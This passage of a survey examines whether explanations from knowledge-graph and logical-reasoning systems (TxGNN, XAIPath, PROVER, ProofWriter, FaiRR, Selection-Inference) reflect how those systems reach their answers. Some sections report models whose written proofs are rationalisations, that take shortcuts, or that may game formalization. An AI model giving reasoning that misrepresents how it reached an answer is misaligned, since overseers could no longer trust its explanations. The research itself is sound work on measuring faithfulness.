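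The tool also made answers less accurate on three of the four datasets. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| | Chemistry marking | Fact-checking | Table claims | Code output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the answer | 28 | 59 | 49 | 40 |
| Tool works out the answer | 29 | 50 | 28 | 30 |

Mistakes in writing the tool call probably explain some of the loss. But a tool also follows the structure it is given even when that structure is wrong, whereas a model can ignore its own faulty checklist and answer from the evidence. On fact-checking, the models did best without a checklist, at 82 per cent. Computing an answer from a graph involves the same trade-off, and the system's accuracy depends on the quality of the graph and query.

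### Answers completed from memory

Many systems use the database when they can and the language model when they can't. Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of the Oscar winners and their American directors, designed Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR) to rely more on the database. A language model builds two chains of relations, one at a time. The main chain leads from the question to a set of candidates, and the constraint chain filters them. The system then translates the chains into SPARQL and runs them on the graph.

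One question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The main chain finds eight teams he played for, and the constraint chain keeps the one with that song, Washington Huskies football. Two earlier systems, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, fell back on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington". They explore the graph entity by entity and keep only a few entities at each step, so they can discard the correct one early.

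If CCoR's constraint chain fails, the language model filters the candidates using its parametric knowledge. If the main chain fails, the model answers the whole question without the graph. An answer scores 1 if it was computed entirely on the graph, 0.5 if the model completed it using parametric knowledge, and 0 if it came from parametric knowledge alone. The Knowledge Grounded Rate is the average of these scores over all questions, and multiplying it by F1 gives Faithful-F1.

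With GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, the results on the two Freebase question sets were:

| | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, grounded rate | WebQSP, Faithful-F1 | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, grounded rate | CWQ, Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
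| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The constraint chain accounts for much of CCoR's lead on CWQ. Without it, the grounded rate fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit constraints, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini meant that more answers were completed on the graph, raising the grounded rate from 61.9 to 77.3. The share of questions with a correct answer rose only from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent.

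The rate is useful because it separates answers that count the same towards accuracy, but it is an average, so different mixes of answers can produce the same rate. A rate of 69.1 could mean that the database computed 69 per cent of the answers and the model recalled the rest, or that the database computed only 38 per cent and the model completed all the others from memory.

Faithful-F1 has a similar weakness, because it multiplies two averages. If a system answers one question from the graph incorrectly and another from memory correctly, its grounded rate and F1 are both 50 per cent. Its Faithful-F1 is then 25 per cent, even though none of its answers was both correct and grounded.

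The rate also doesn't measure whether the query matched the question. The answer about *Labyrinth* would count as 1 because the database computed all of it, even though the query never linked the game to its publisher.

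## Drug predictions explained to clinicians by paths through a medical graph

Drug repurposing means finding new uses for existing drugs. Developers already know a good deal about these drugs' safety, so a new use can reach patients sooner and more cheaply than a new drug. Machine-learning systems can rank thousands of candidates, but experts must still decide which to test in the laboratory, and a score alone gives them little basis for choosing. Some systems therefore display a path through a medical knowledge graph that links the drug to the disease.

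TxGNN, which Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) describe in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, finds its paths afterwards. A graph neural network scores each drug using the whole graph, and a second program, the Explainer, then selects edges to display. Its path from a rare disorder of water and sodium balance (NSIAD) to a suggested drug runs through two genes and a more common disease:

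```
NSIAD -- AVPR2 -- congestive heart failure -- NPR1 -- amyl nitrite
```

### How TxGNN ranks drugs

The graph has 123,527 nodes, including 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs, and about 8.1 million edges. For 92 per cent of the diseases there is no approved drug, so a system can't simply look for drugs that resemble an existing treatment. TxGNN scores a drug for a disease in four steps:

1. Every node starts with a random vector. The network averages the neighbours' messages separately for each type of relation, using a different matrix for each. Training adjusts the matrices, first to predict edges of every kind and then only those between drugs and diseases.
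2. The system looks for similar diseases by counting the genes, symptoms, exposures and related diseases that two diseases share.
3. It mixes the disease's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the most similar diseases. The share c that comes from other diseases depends on the disease's number of links, n:

   c = 0.7 × e^(−0.7n) + 0.2

4. It multiplies the disease vector, the drug vector and a vector for the relation (such as "treats") entry by entry, adds up the products to get s, and converts s to a probability:

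   probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 2, for example, the probability is 0.88. Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN on diseases whose known drugs they had withheld from training. It scored 19 per cent higher at predicting treatments than the best of eight other methods.

The third step makes the predictions harder to explain. For a disease with no links, c is 0.9, so 90% of the mixture comes from other diseases. With five links, the share is still 22%. The borrowed information doesn't pass along an edge of the graph, so a path can't show it directly. The NSIAD path may contain a trace of it, since congestive heart failure shares the gene AVPR2. But a reader can't tell from the path which diseases TxGNN borrowed from, or how much.

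### Masking edges until the prediction changes

The Explainer uses GraphMask, the method that Aglionby and Teufel recommended for the ConceptNet systems. Once TxGNN is trained, a small additional network looks at the messages from both ends of an edge and gives the edge a value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.5, the message passes unchanged (z = 1). Otherwise a baseline vector takes its place (z = 0):

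message used = z × original message + (1 − z) × baseline

Training sets the baselines, one for each relation in each round of messages. It also sets the weights of the small network, using this objective:

number of edges kept + λ × [(masked prediction − original prediction)² − β]

Training adjusts the small network's weights to minimize this total and λ to maximize it. If masking changes the predictions by more than the margin β, λ rises and training reopens some edges. If the change stays within the margin, training can mask more edges. Nearly all edges start open, because masking them at random would distort the predictions so much that training would do little except correct them.

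Huang and colleagues call the second part of this objective "faithfulness", which is a sufficiency requirement in the terms used here. The baselines reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because every node still receives a message from every neighbour, but they can also carry information. If the program masks all of a disease's links to genes, the disease still receives the baseline for that relation, so the network can detect that such links exist. The prediction may therefore depend on more of the graph than the edges the mask keeps.

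Huang and colleagues checked the mask by running TxGNN on the two parts of the graph separately. They measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the system ranks every true drug–disease pair above every false one.

| Edges used | Share of the graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Importance below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

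Accuracy stays close to its usual level when the model uses only the kept edges, and drops sharply when they are removed. But the kept edges are 14.9 per cent of 8.1 million, or about 1.2 million, while the path from NSIAD to amyl nitrite has four. The accuracy figures are averages over many pairs, so they support the mask as a whole but provide very little evidence about a single path that a clinician reads.

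### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

To test whether the paths help people, Huang and colleagues recruited five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each participant judged the accuracy of 16 TxGNN predictions, 12 of which were correct. Participants saw only TxGNN's answer and confidence score for some predictions, and also saw paths for others. The researchers varied the order and the condition across participants.

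| | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy only narrowly (p = 0.044, with no correction for testing several outcomes). Eleven of the twelve participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

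However, someone who agreed with every prediction would have scored 75 per cent, because 12 of the 16 were right. Much of the improvement could therefore come from participants agreeing more often when they saw paths. Their score without paths is what a person would get by accepting 58 per cent of the predictions at random. With paths they scored above 75 per cent, which indiscriminate agreement can't produce, so they may have shown some discernment. But if they saw paths for half of the 192 judgements, they got four more answers right than they would have by always agreeing.

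Huang and colleagues give no separate result for the four wrong predictions, so the study doesn't show whether paths helped participants catch errors. If a quarter of the predictions shown with paths were wrong, participants could have caught anywhere from a sixth of the errors to all of them and still scored 79.2 per cent overall. Paths made participants more confident in the correct predictions, but a convincing path could also make them more confident in a wrong one, which is more dangerous in medicine. In an earlier, 2023 version of the article, *Zero-shot drug repurposing with geometric deep learning and clinician centered design*, the researchers wrote that paths helped participants tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, but the only accuracy figure they cited was the same overall gain.

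Even a clear improvement on the wrong predictions wouldn't show that the paths are faithful, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave in their example of highlighted words. Experts could use the facts in a path to judge the drug for themselves. The extra 40 seconds per prediction fit this explanation. An experimenter could test it by showing some participants true paths made of edges that the mask had rejected. If those participants did just as well, the benefit would come from the medical facts and not from insight into TxGNN.

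An explanation can agree with the medical literature without showing whether the drug would help or harm. TxGNN's first choice for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, is the sleeping drug zolpidem, and the explanation involves the gene GABRG2. Huang and colleagues cite reports that zolpidem can temporarily activate dormant neurons, which makes the path plausible even though a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. But the path's links between drug and gene and between gene and disorder don't specify the drug's effect on the patient, so the reader has to infer it.

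*molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for experts at Boehringer Ingelheim that separates the reasons for a candidate's score from the check on it. Each score is a weighted sum of evidence from genetics, other molecular data and the literature, so the tool can show how much each source contributed. Experts afterwards look up paths between the drug's target and the disease in PrimeKG, a public medical graph, to see whether outside knowledge supports the candidate, and this check doesn't require them to assume that the paths produced the score.

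### Agents that walk to the answer

Other systems make the prediction by following a path. MINERVA trains an agent, a program that makes a series of choices, to walk through a graph. *Explainable Biomedical Recommendations via Reinforcement Learning Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (Edwards, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to drug data at AstraZeneca. To predict what a drug might treat, the agent starts at the drug. At each step, it follows an edge from its current node or stays where it is. Its answer is the node it has reached after a fixed number of steps, and training rewards it for ending at a correct one.

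MINERVA's prediction depends on its route, but TxGNN's may not depend on the path it displays. In one case, MINERVA predicted that the cholesterol drug simvastatin binds to the gene UGT1A1, using a route through other genes that, according to the graph, simvastatin also binds to. Experts saw that these edges should have been labeled "affects", so they could dismiss the prediction. Finding the same errors in a post-hoc path would not show whether they had influenced the score.

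A path still doesn't show why the agent chose each edge. A neural network makes those choices using vectors for the entities and relations, and these vectors can contain much of the answer. Edwards and colleagues retrained MINERVA with vectors from TransE, a model that predicts links directly without following a path. On one task, the share of queries with a correct first answer rose from 18.6 to 32.7 per cent. The graph and the form of the paths were the same, so the improvement came from information that the paths don't show.

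Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, adapted MINERVA to find more informative routes. Their system, REx, gives the agent a reward only if it reaches the right disease, and the size of the reward depends on how specific the nodes along the way are. The basic measure of a node's specificity is:

specificity = −log(links of the node / triples in the graph)

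In a graph of 2 million triples, a node with 20,000 links scores 4.6 and a node with 20 links scores 11.5. REx ends the walk as soon as the agent reaches the disease. It then keeps the most specific route of each type and merges these routes into a small graph with added category labels.

On Hetionet, a medical graph with about 45,000 entities, REx ranked a correct disease first for 33.8 per cent of queries, compared with 26.4 per cent for MINERVA. Two life-science graduates who knew the field rated ten randomly chosen explanations from each system on a scale from 1 to 5, and REx scored higher on all ten. The consistency is encouraging, but these are two people's satisfaction ratings, which measure plausibility and may partly reflect a preference for REx's fuller graphs.

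REx's claim to faithfulness is also weaker than MINERVA's, because it chooses which routes to display by their specificity and may show one that the agent rarely took. Nunes and colleagues suggest using REx to explain hypotheses from other systems as well, in which case the paths would again be post-hoc explanations.

### Removing the path itself

Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, tested single paths, which the TxGNN figures don't do. Their system, XAIPath, also explains a graph neural network after the fact. It lists the paths between a drug and a disease up to a chosen length, runs the network on each path alone, and displays the path with the highest score. With a limit of six nodes, the search for one drug and diabetes produced almost 900,000 paths and took about 44 hours, so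 a faster version groups similar paths and scores the groups first.

This is a severe sufficiency test for every path, because the network trained on a graph of 8.8 million edges and now has to score a fragment with about three. Such a fragment is an extreme case of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, so a high score might reflect how the network handles tiny graphs.

The researchers also removed the top path, about three edges, for each of 3,480 drug–disease pairs and ran the network again on the rest of the graph. Its ability to separate true pairs from false ones fell from 0.991 to 0.945, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the ten drugs it ranked highest for malaria, the score fell by an average of 5.3 per cent (range 0.05 to 14.1). Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues conclude that the paths are necessary to maintain performance. Removing three edges out of millions had a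 measurable effect, which is better evidence than TxGNN offers for its paths. But each malaria drug kept most of its score, and for at least one the path made practically no difference. Removing three other edges close to the same drug would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen path.

They also compared the paths with DrugMechDB, a collection of drug mechanisms written by experts. The top path matched the experts' mechanism in 52 per cent of 82 cases. The faster version scored 71 per cent, but it dropped 20 of the cases, and the original method scored 70 per cent on the rest. The apparent gain comes almost entirely from dropping those cases, although the researchers credit better ranking.

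One of XAIPath's best-scoring paths links the cancer drug capecitabine to Duchenne muscular dystrophy in a way that makes no biological sense. The researchers suggest that users discard such candidates. This is good advice if the path is faithful, because the network then had a bad reason for its prediction. But if the path is unfaithful, a user could reject a promising drug because of an edge that hardly affected its score.

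### Removing evidence and running the system again

*Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes DrugKLM, which gives a language model facts from a graph as input. DrugKLM collects three kinds of evidence for each drug and disease. Drug evidence includes paths from PrimeKG, official drug labels and sentences from the literature. Gene evidence covers genes linked to both the drug and the disease, and pathway evidence describes how the drug changes gene activity in cells. The model summarises the evidence, assesses the risks and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

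Wei and colleagues tested which evidence mattered by removing one kind at a time and rerunning the scoring. They judged each run using survival in 12 cancers, checking whether patients lived longer when the gene activity in their tumours resembled the pattern that the drug produces, not whether patients who took the drug lived longer. With all the evidence included, higher confidence was associated with longer survival, but the correlation was weak (−0.149, where a negative value is the desired direction). Removing any kind of evidence weakened the correlation further, and removing pathway evidence weakened it most.

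The scores therefore depended on the evidence to some extent. The test can't isolate the effect of the graph paths, because they were removed together with labels and literature, and the gene evidence contained other paths from the same graph. It also measures how well a whole set of scores matches survival, so it doesn't show which drugs' scores changed. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed number of points for each kind of evidence, the correlation fell more than it did when they removed any of the evidence. This could be because the model weighs the evidence well, or because it adds what it learned in training about well-known cancer drugs. A more direct test would remove only the paths and record how each drug's score changed.

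### Paths through heavily connected nodes

Some nodes in medical graphs, such as common diseases and widely used drugs, have thousands of links. A node with 10 neighbours is in the middle of 45 two-edge paths, and one with 1,000 neighbours is in the middle of 499,500. A path search is therefore likely to go through a heavily connected node, whether or not that node has anything to do with how the drug works. Nunes and colleagues give the example of a path stating that sunitinib is an anti-cancer agent, that such agents treat cancer, and that renal cancer is a cancer, which is all true but would teach a doctor nothing. REx rewards paths through specific nodes, but on PrimeKG it still produced many that only connect drugs with the diseases they already treat.

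The number of links a drug has in the graph can also affect the predictions. When experts reviewed the top 30 drugs for each of five cancers, Wei and colleagues found that TxGNN more often favoured older chemotherapies with many links in medical graphs, such as lomustine and carmustine, while DrugKLM more often favoured drugs aimed at a specific mutation.

Developers have responded by steering explanations away from these nodes. REx rewards the agent for avoiding them, and the faster version of XAIPath deletes every node with more than 1,000 neighbours before it looks for paths. The resulting explanations are easier to read and probably closer to what a biologist wants to know. But XAIPath's network trained on the graph with those nodes in it. If it ranks a drug highly because the drug is connected to almost everything, a faithful explanation would have to include the nodes that the search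 removed.

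## Proof graphs for questions about stated facts and rules

In the tasks described here, a short list of English facts and rules determines the answer to every question, and a logic program can work out the correct proofs in advance. Researchers can then score a model's proof separately from its answer. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the correct paths through a medical graph, so researchers often ask experts to judge an explanation.

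This example is adapted from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*:

- Fact 1: The circuit has a battery.
- Fact 2: The wire is metal.
- Rule 1: A circuit with a battery that isn't flat is powered.
- Rule 2: A circuit without a switch is complete.
- Rule 3: A metal wire conducts.
- Rule 4: If the circuit is powered and complete and the wire conducts, current runs through the circuit.

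The system must judge the statement "Current runs through the circuit". It is true, and this graph proves it:

```
Fact 1 ----------------------+
Assumed: battery not flat ---+--> Rule 1 (powered) ----+
Assumed: no switch -------------> Rule 2 (complete) ---+--> Rule 4 (current runs)
Fact 2 -------------------------> Rule 3 (conducts) ---+
```

The list does not include a flat battery or a switch, so the proof treats both as false by negation as failure. "The switch is on" is also false because it has no proof. Adding the fact "The battery is flat" would stop Rule 1 from applying and make the statement about the current false too.

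The depth of a proof is the number of rules on its longest branch, which is two here. Most of the systems below use questions that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson generated from logic programs in 2020 for the RuleTaker model. These questions have proofs up to depth five.

### A proof predicted beside the answer

PROVER, the system of Saha and colleagues, predicts a proof graph at the same time as the answer. The language model RoBERTa encodes the facts, rules and statement as vectors, and three small networks use the result:

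- The answer network takes a single vector that summarises the whole input and outputs true or false.
- The node network takes the average vector of each fact or rule and predicts whether that sentence belongs in the proof. It does the same for the negation-as-failure node.
- The edge network takes the vectors of two nodes, along with the difference between them, and predicts whether an edge runs from the first to the second.

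Training adds up the errors of all three networks and adjusts their weights together with RoBERTa's. An optimisation program then picks the edges that best fit the predicted probabilities. It allows edges only between chosen nodes, forbids edges that lead into a fact, and requires the graph to be connected. To enforce connectivity, it sends one unit of flow per node into a single starting node and lets each node drain one unit. All the flow can drain only if every node is linked to the start. Without this constraint, only 57 proofs came out disconnected, so PROVER had mostly learned to produce connected graphs.

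The constraints make the graph look like a proof, but they don't connect it to the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers and proofs on 20,192 test questions:

| Depth | Answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| All | 99.3 | 87.1 |

A proof is scored as correct only if every node and edge matches a correct proof. At depth five, PROVER found six of the seven edges on average, but it gave a correct answer with an incorrect proof for about 34 per cent of the questions.

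The proof that PROVER displays has no effect on its answer, because the answer network receives neither the nodes nor the edges. Deleting the other two networks after training would leave every answer the same. However, learning to predict proofs does affect the shared weights, and this made the answers better. After training only on questions that need no rules, PROVER answered 68.7 per cent of the full test correctly, compared with 53.5 per cent for RuleTaker, which has no proof networks.

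### Why matching accuracies are weak evidence

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that another design could predict the answer from the proof. They argue that PROVER's answers and proofs are consistent anyway, because it almost never gives a correct proof with a wrong answer. The proof is correct for 87.1 per cent of questions, and the proof and answer are both correct for the same percentage.

With 99.3 per cent of answers correct, that would happen even if the two outputs were unrelated. Chance alone would make both correct on 0.993 × 0.871 = 86.5 per cent of questions, only 0.6 points below the real figure. Sun and colleagues retrained PROVER on fewer questions, which gives a more informative comparison because the answers are less accurate. The last column below is the product of the first two percentages:

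| Training questions | Answer correct | Proof correct | Both correct | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.3 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 38.3 |
| About 70,000 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.5 |

With 1,000 training questions, knowing that a proof is correct barely helps predict whether the answer is correct. With 10,000, the proof and the answer are both right or both wrong more often than chance would predict, although the proof still can't affect the answer. This happens because some questions are easier than others for both parts of the system, and both parts rely on the same encoder. If RoBERTa's vectors didn't distinguish a metal wire from a plastic one, the answer and the proof could both be wrong. Agreement between the two outputs therefore can't show that one depends on the other.

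### Making the answer depend on the predicted proof

Sun and colleagues object that PROVER's proof takes no explicit part in predicting the answer, so nothing ensures that it helps. Their system, PROBR, predicts the nodes and edges first and then calculates a score for each possible answer:

score(answer) = W(answer) × Π N(node, answer) × Π E(two nodes, edge, answer)

W comes from the vector for the whole input. Each N depends on whether a particular node is in the proof, and each E depends on whether two nodes and the edge between them are in the proof. The system divides the score for "true" by the sum of the scores for "true" and "false" to get the probability of "true".

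In an invented example, W favours "false" by 2 to 1 for the statement "The wire conducts". The presence of "The wire is metal" favours "true" by 3 to 1, and its edge to Rule 3 favours "true" by 4 to 1. Together they favour "true" by 12 to 2, a probability of 86 per cent, so the proof has changed the answer. If W had favoured "true" by 1,000 to 1, the proof would hardly have mattered. The sentence vectors also contain information from the rest of the input, so N and E can favour an answer for reasons that the graph doesn't show.

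PROBR's proofs were somewhat better than PROVER's, with 72.2 per cent correct at depth five. When both systems were trained only on questions of depth zero and one, then tested up to depth five, PROBR answered 97.7 per cent correctly and PROVER 73.7 per cent, but their proof accuracy was almost identical, at 63.9 and 63.8 per cent. The 24-point gain in answer accuracy therefore didn't come from more correct proofs. Partly correct proofs may have helped, or the new training method may have improved the encoder.

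An evaluator could test this directly by switching nodes on or off and recalculating the answer, which PROBR's design allows without retraining. Sun and colleagues report only accuracies, which don't show how often the proof determines the answer.

### Writing the whole proof or one inference at a time

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a language model with 11 billion weights to write proofs as text, and compared two ways of doing it. In the All-At-Once version, the model receives the statement, facts and rules, then writes the answer followed by the complete proof. The written proof can't have influenced the answer, because the answer comes first.

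The Iterative version works in small steps:

1. The model receives the facts and rules without the statement. It writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule, then cites the sentences behind it.
2. A program adds the conclusion to the list of facts.
3. The two steps repeat until the model writes "None".
4. The program searches the conclusions for the statement, which makes the answer "true", or for its negation, which makes it "false". If it finds neither, a positive statement counts as false. In a second version of the questions, which doesn't use negation as failure, the answer is "unknown".

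In one example, the facts include "Charlie is blue" and "Charlie is big". The model can conclude that Charlie is kind because blue people are kind, then that he is young because kind people are young, and finally that he is quiet because big, young people are quiet. The program finds "Charlie is quiet" and answers "true".

The model still writes the graph, but the program now computes the answer from the graph's conclusions. Without the line "Charlie is quiet", the program would have answered "false". The earlier conclusions also affect the answer, because the model learned to apply one rule at a time and needs "Charlie is young" in the list before it can take the last step.

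An answer of "false" can be harder to explain. If the model derives neither the statement nor its negation, it has no proof to show, and a reader can't tell whether no proof exists or the model stopped searching too soon.

The two versions did about equally well on proofs as deep as those in their training data, but not on deeper ones. Here are their scores after training on proofs up to depth three:

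| | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-At-Once, answers | 99.2 | 95.4 | 72.9 |
| All-At-Once, proofs | 93.4 | 69.9 | 27.4 |
| All-At-Once, confirmed proofs | 93.2 | 66.7 | 13.8 |
| Iterative, answers | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Iterative, proofs | 90.4 | 88.9 | 87.8 |

For the third row, Tafjord and colleagues presented each step of a proof to the model as a separate question. At depth five, the model confirmed every step in only half of its correct proofs. The model may also confirm a step when tested this way without having used it to answer the original question.

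### What stays hidden inside a step

Tafjord and colleagues call the Iterative proofs faithful because the model took every step. The model did generate each conclusion, but it may not have used the sentences it cites. It writes each conclusion before its citations, and it can use the entire list of facts and rules when it does. On questions that need only one rule, the Iterative version gave 99.8 per cent correct answers but only 95.4 per cent correct proofs. In some of the cases where only the proof was wrong, it probably reached the right conclusion and then cited the wrong sentences.

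Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, tested the citations by changing the input. They chose lists of facts and rules on which Iterative ProofWriter had made errors, deleted every irrelevant sentence, and then put the sentences back one by one. One test began with just two sentences:

- If someone is blue then they are quiet.
- Chris is blue.

ProofWriter correctly concluded "Chris is quiet". When Sanyal and colleagues added "Steve is blue" to the text, it instead concluded "Dave is quiet", although the text doesn't mention Dave, and cited the same two sentences as before. The added sentence changed the conclusion but didn't appear in the proof, so the proof left out something the conclusion depended on. Because the researchers started from known errors, the test doesn't show how often this happens.

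Their own system, FaiRR, divides each step among three networks:

| Network | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | Statement, all facts, all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | Statement, all facts, chosen rule | The facts to use with the rule |
| Composer | Chosen rule and facts only | A new conclusion |

As in ProofWriter, a program adds the conclusion to the facts and finally searches for the statement. The composer receives "Steve is blue" only if the fact selector chooses it, and the sentence then appears in the proof. The choice of sentences now comes before the conclusion and limits what can affect it.

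The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions, where FaiRR answered 99.2 per cent correctly and ProofWriter 99.8 per cent. When the researchers replaced the names with unfamiliar ones, ProofWriter's accuracy fell to 89.6 per cent and FaiRR's only to 96.8 per cent. FaiRR had no advantage when they replaced adjectives such as "blue".

In a sample of 50 FaiRR errors, 20 per cent came from the composer drawing a wrong conclusion from the right inputs, and the other 80 per cent came from stopping too early. FaiRR's proofs also don't show why the selectors chose a particular rule. Both selectors receive the statement, so they could in principle favour rules that lead to a verdict they already predict.

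### Keeping the question from the step-writer

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applied the same division to general language models. In each step, one call to the model receives the question and all the text and selects a few sentences. This call can't make up a fact, because it only ranks sentences from the text. A second call receives only the selected sentences and writes what follows from them. The system adds the result to the text, and after a fixed number of steps, the last result is the answer.

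For the question "What colour is Greg?", the model first selected "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and inferred that lions are white. It then selected that new rule with "Greg is a lion", and inferred that Greg is white. The second call's input didn't include the question, so it couldn't guess an answer and present it as a deduction. If the text had also mentioned a green lion, the selection would show that the answer was based on the facts about Brian, but not why the model chose them over the facts about the green lion.

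In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) found the kind of error that this separation prevents. EntailmentWriter, an earlier system, receives the question while it writes each inference. On ProofWriter's questions, its last inference often helped answer the question but didn't follow from the sentences the system had selected.

Iterative ProofWriter already hid the question from the model, so hiding the question isn't enough by itself. FaiRR and Selection-Inference also hide the unselected sentences, which prevents errors like the one about Dave.

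Dividing the work also made a small model more accurate. On ten sets of reasoning questions, a model with 7 billion weights averaged 58.8 per cent with Selection-Inference and 41.3 per cent with a chain of thought. A model forty times larger averaged 44.0 per cent with a chain of thought.

### Taking away the facts

Creswell and Shanahan then tested whether answers depended on the reasoning. They used ProofWriter questions and removed all the facts, leaving only the rules needed for the proof. Without "Charlie is blue", for instance, no valid proof can show that Charlie is quiet. They compared two systems built on the same 7-billion-weight model. One wrote a whole proof and then an answer. The other was a trained version of Selection-Inference with an additional network, the halter, which decides when the latest conclusion settles the question. The percentages of correct answers were:

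| | Facts and rules | Rules only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, then answer | 65.4 | 61.2 | 4.3 |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3 | 29.5 | 48.8 |

The first system barely needed the facts, so its answers can't have depended much on valid proofs. It gave the proof before the answer, unlike All-At-Once ProofWriter, but this order did not make the model use the proof. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the model took a shortcut, such as finding a rule whose conclusion resembled the question.

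The comparison exaggerates the difference between the systems, though, because the first had to answer "true" or "false" and could be right half the time by guessing. The second could also answer "unknown", and did so on 69.7 per cent of the questions without facts.

That leaves about 30.3 per cent of questions on which Selection-Inference did give an answer. Since it answered 29.5 per cent of all questions correctly, nearly all the answers in this group must have been right, which guessing can't explain. Creswell and Shanahan warn that the rules can reveal the answer. If the last rule in a proof ends with "then they are quiet", then "Charlie is quiet" is probably true and "Charlie is not quiet" is probably false. The halter receives both the statement and the latest conclusion, so it could have used this pattern. Although the system was designed to answer only from its reasoning, it apparently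 used a shortcut on about three questions in ten.

### Rule-based proofs in more recent models

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, damaged the steps of proofs about imaginary animals. They changed a step such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", cut off the rest of the proof, and measured the model's confidence. Their measure starts from the margin, which is how far the score for the correct answer exceeds the score for the best alternative:

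loss of confidence = 100 × (margin with intact proof − margin with damaged proof) / |margin with intact proof|

The three models tested were small and from earlier generations, and all answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly with the intact proofs. When the proofs were damaged, the average loss of confidence in the correct answer was 84.3 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6 per cent for Llama 3.1. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables agree on them.) For Gemma 2, the loss was −52.5 per cent, meaning that its confidence rose.

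Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's answer was already fixed and that the written proof was a rationalisation. The result does show that the model does not simply derive its answer from the proof. But such a large change also means that the text affected the model's confidence, though in an unexpected direction. Cutting off the later steps may have caused part of the change, which could be tested by cutting an intact proof at the same point. The study used 100 examples per task.

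Current models are good at judging single proof steps. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed individual steps from a smaller model's proofs and agreed with logic solvers on 1,952 of the 1,957 that the solvers could settle. Long proofs are harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models on problems generated with Prolog, a programming language for logic. Although the problems had no negation or loops, accuracy fell towards chance beyond depth ten. The models increasingly answered that a statement was unprovable, which resembles FaiRR's most common error, stopping too early. The study limited most models to 64,000 tokens of output and noted that a higher limit might have raised their accuracy.

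*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models either to fill in missing parts of a proof or to find its first error. Longer proofs reduced accuracy more on the fill-in task, where every missing part had to be right and so mistakes accumulate.

Translating a question into formal logic lets a program check the steps, but *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out that good accuracy doesn't show whether the translation matches the original text.

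The Prolog study also describes the models' reasoning as often "unfaithful", but the word here means wrong or ungrounded, since the reasoning cited missing facts or obstacles that weren't there. Outsiders can't easily edit the closed models' reasoning to test whether the answers depended on it, because the developers provide only a summary.

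## Proofs whose steps are checked, by a trained verifier or by Lean

A logic program can check proofs for ProofWriter's questions, but not for ordinary science questions, because the facts behind science questions are loosely worded and a step can be reasonable without following any exact rule. Some researchers have therefore trained a second neural network to judge the steps. In mathematics, people and AI systems can instead write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program accepts or rejects every step by fixed rules.

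### Entailment trees

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 proofs for multiple-choice questions from grade-school science. Three trained students wrote the proofs, starting from short sentences of scientific and general knowledge. They combined a few sentences into an intermediate conclusion, then combined these conclusions until they reached the answer. The average proof tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, according to *METGEN* (2022), which describes a system for generating such trees.

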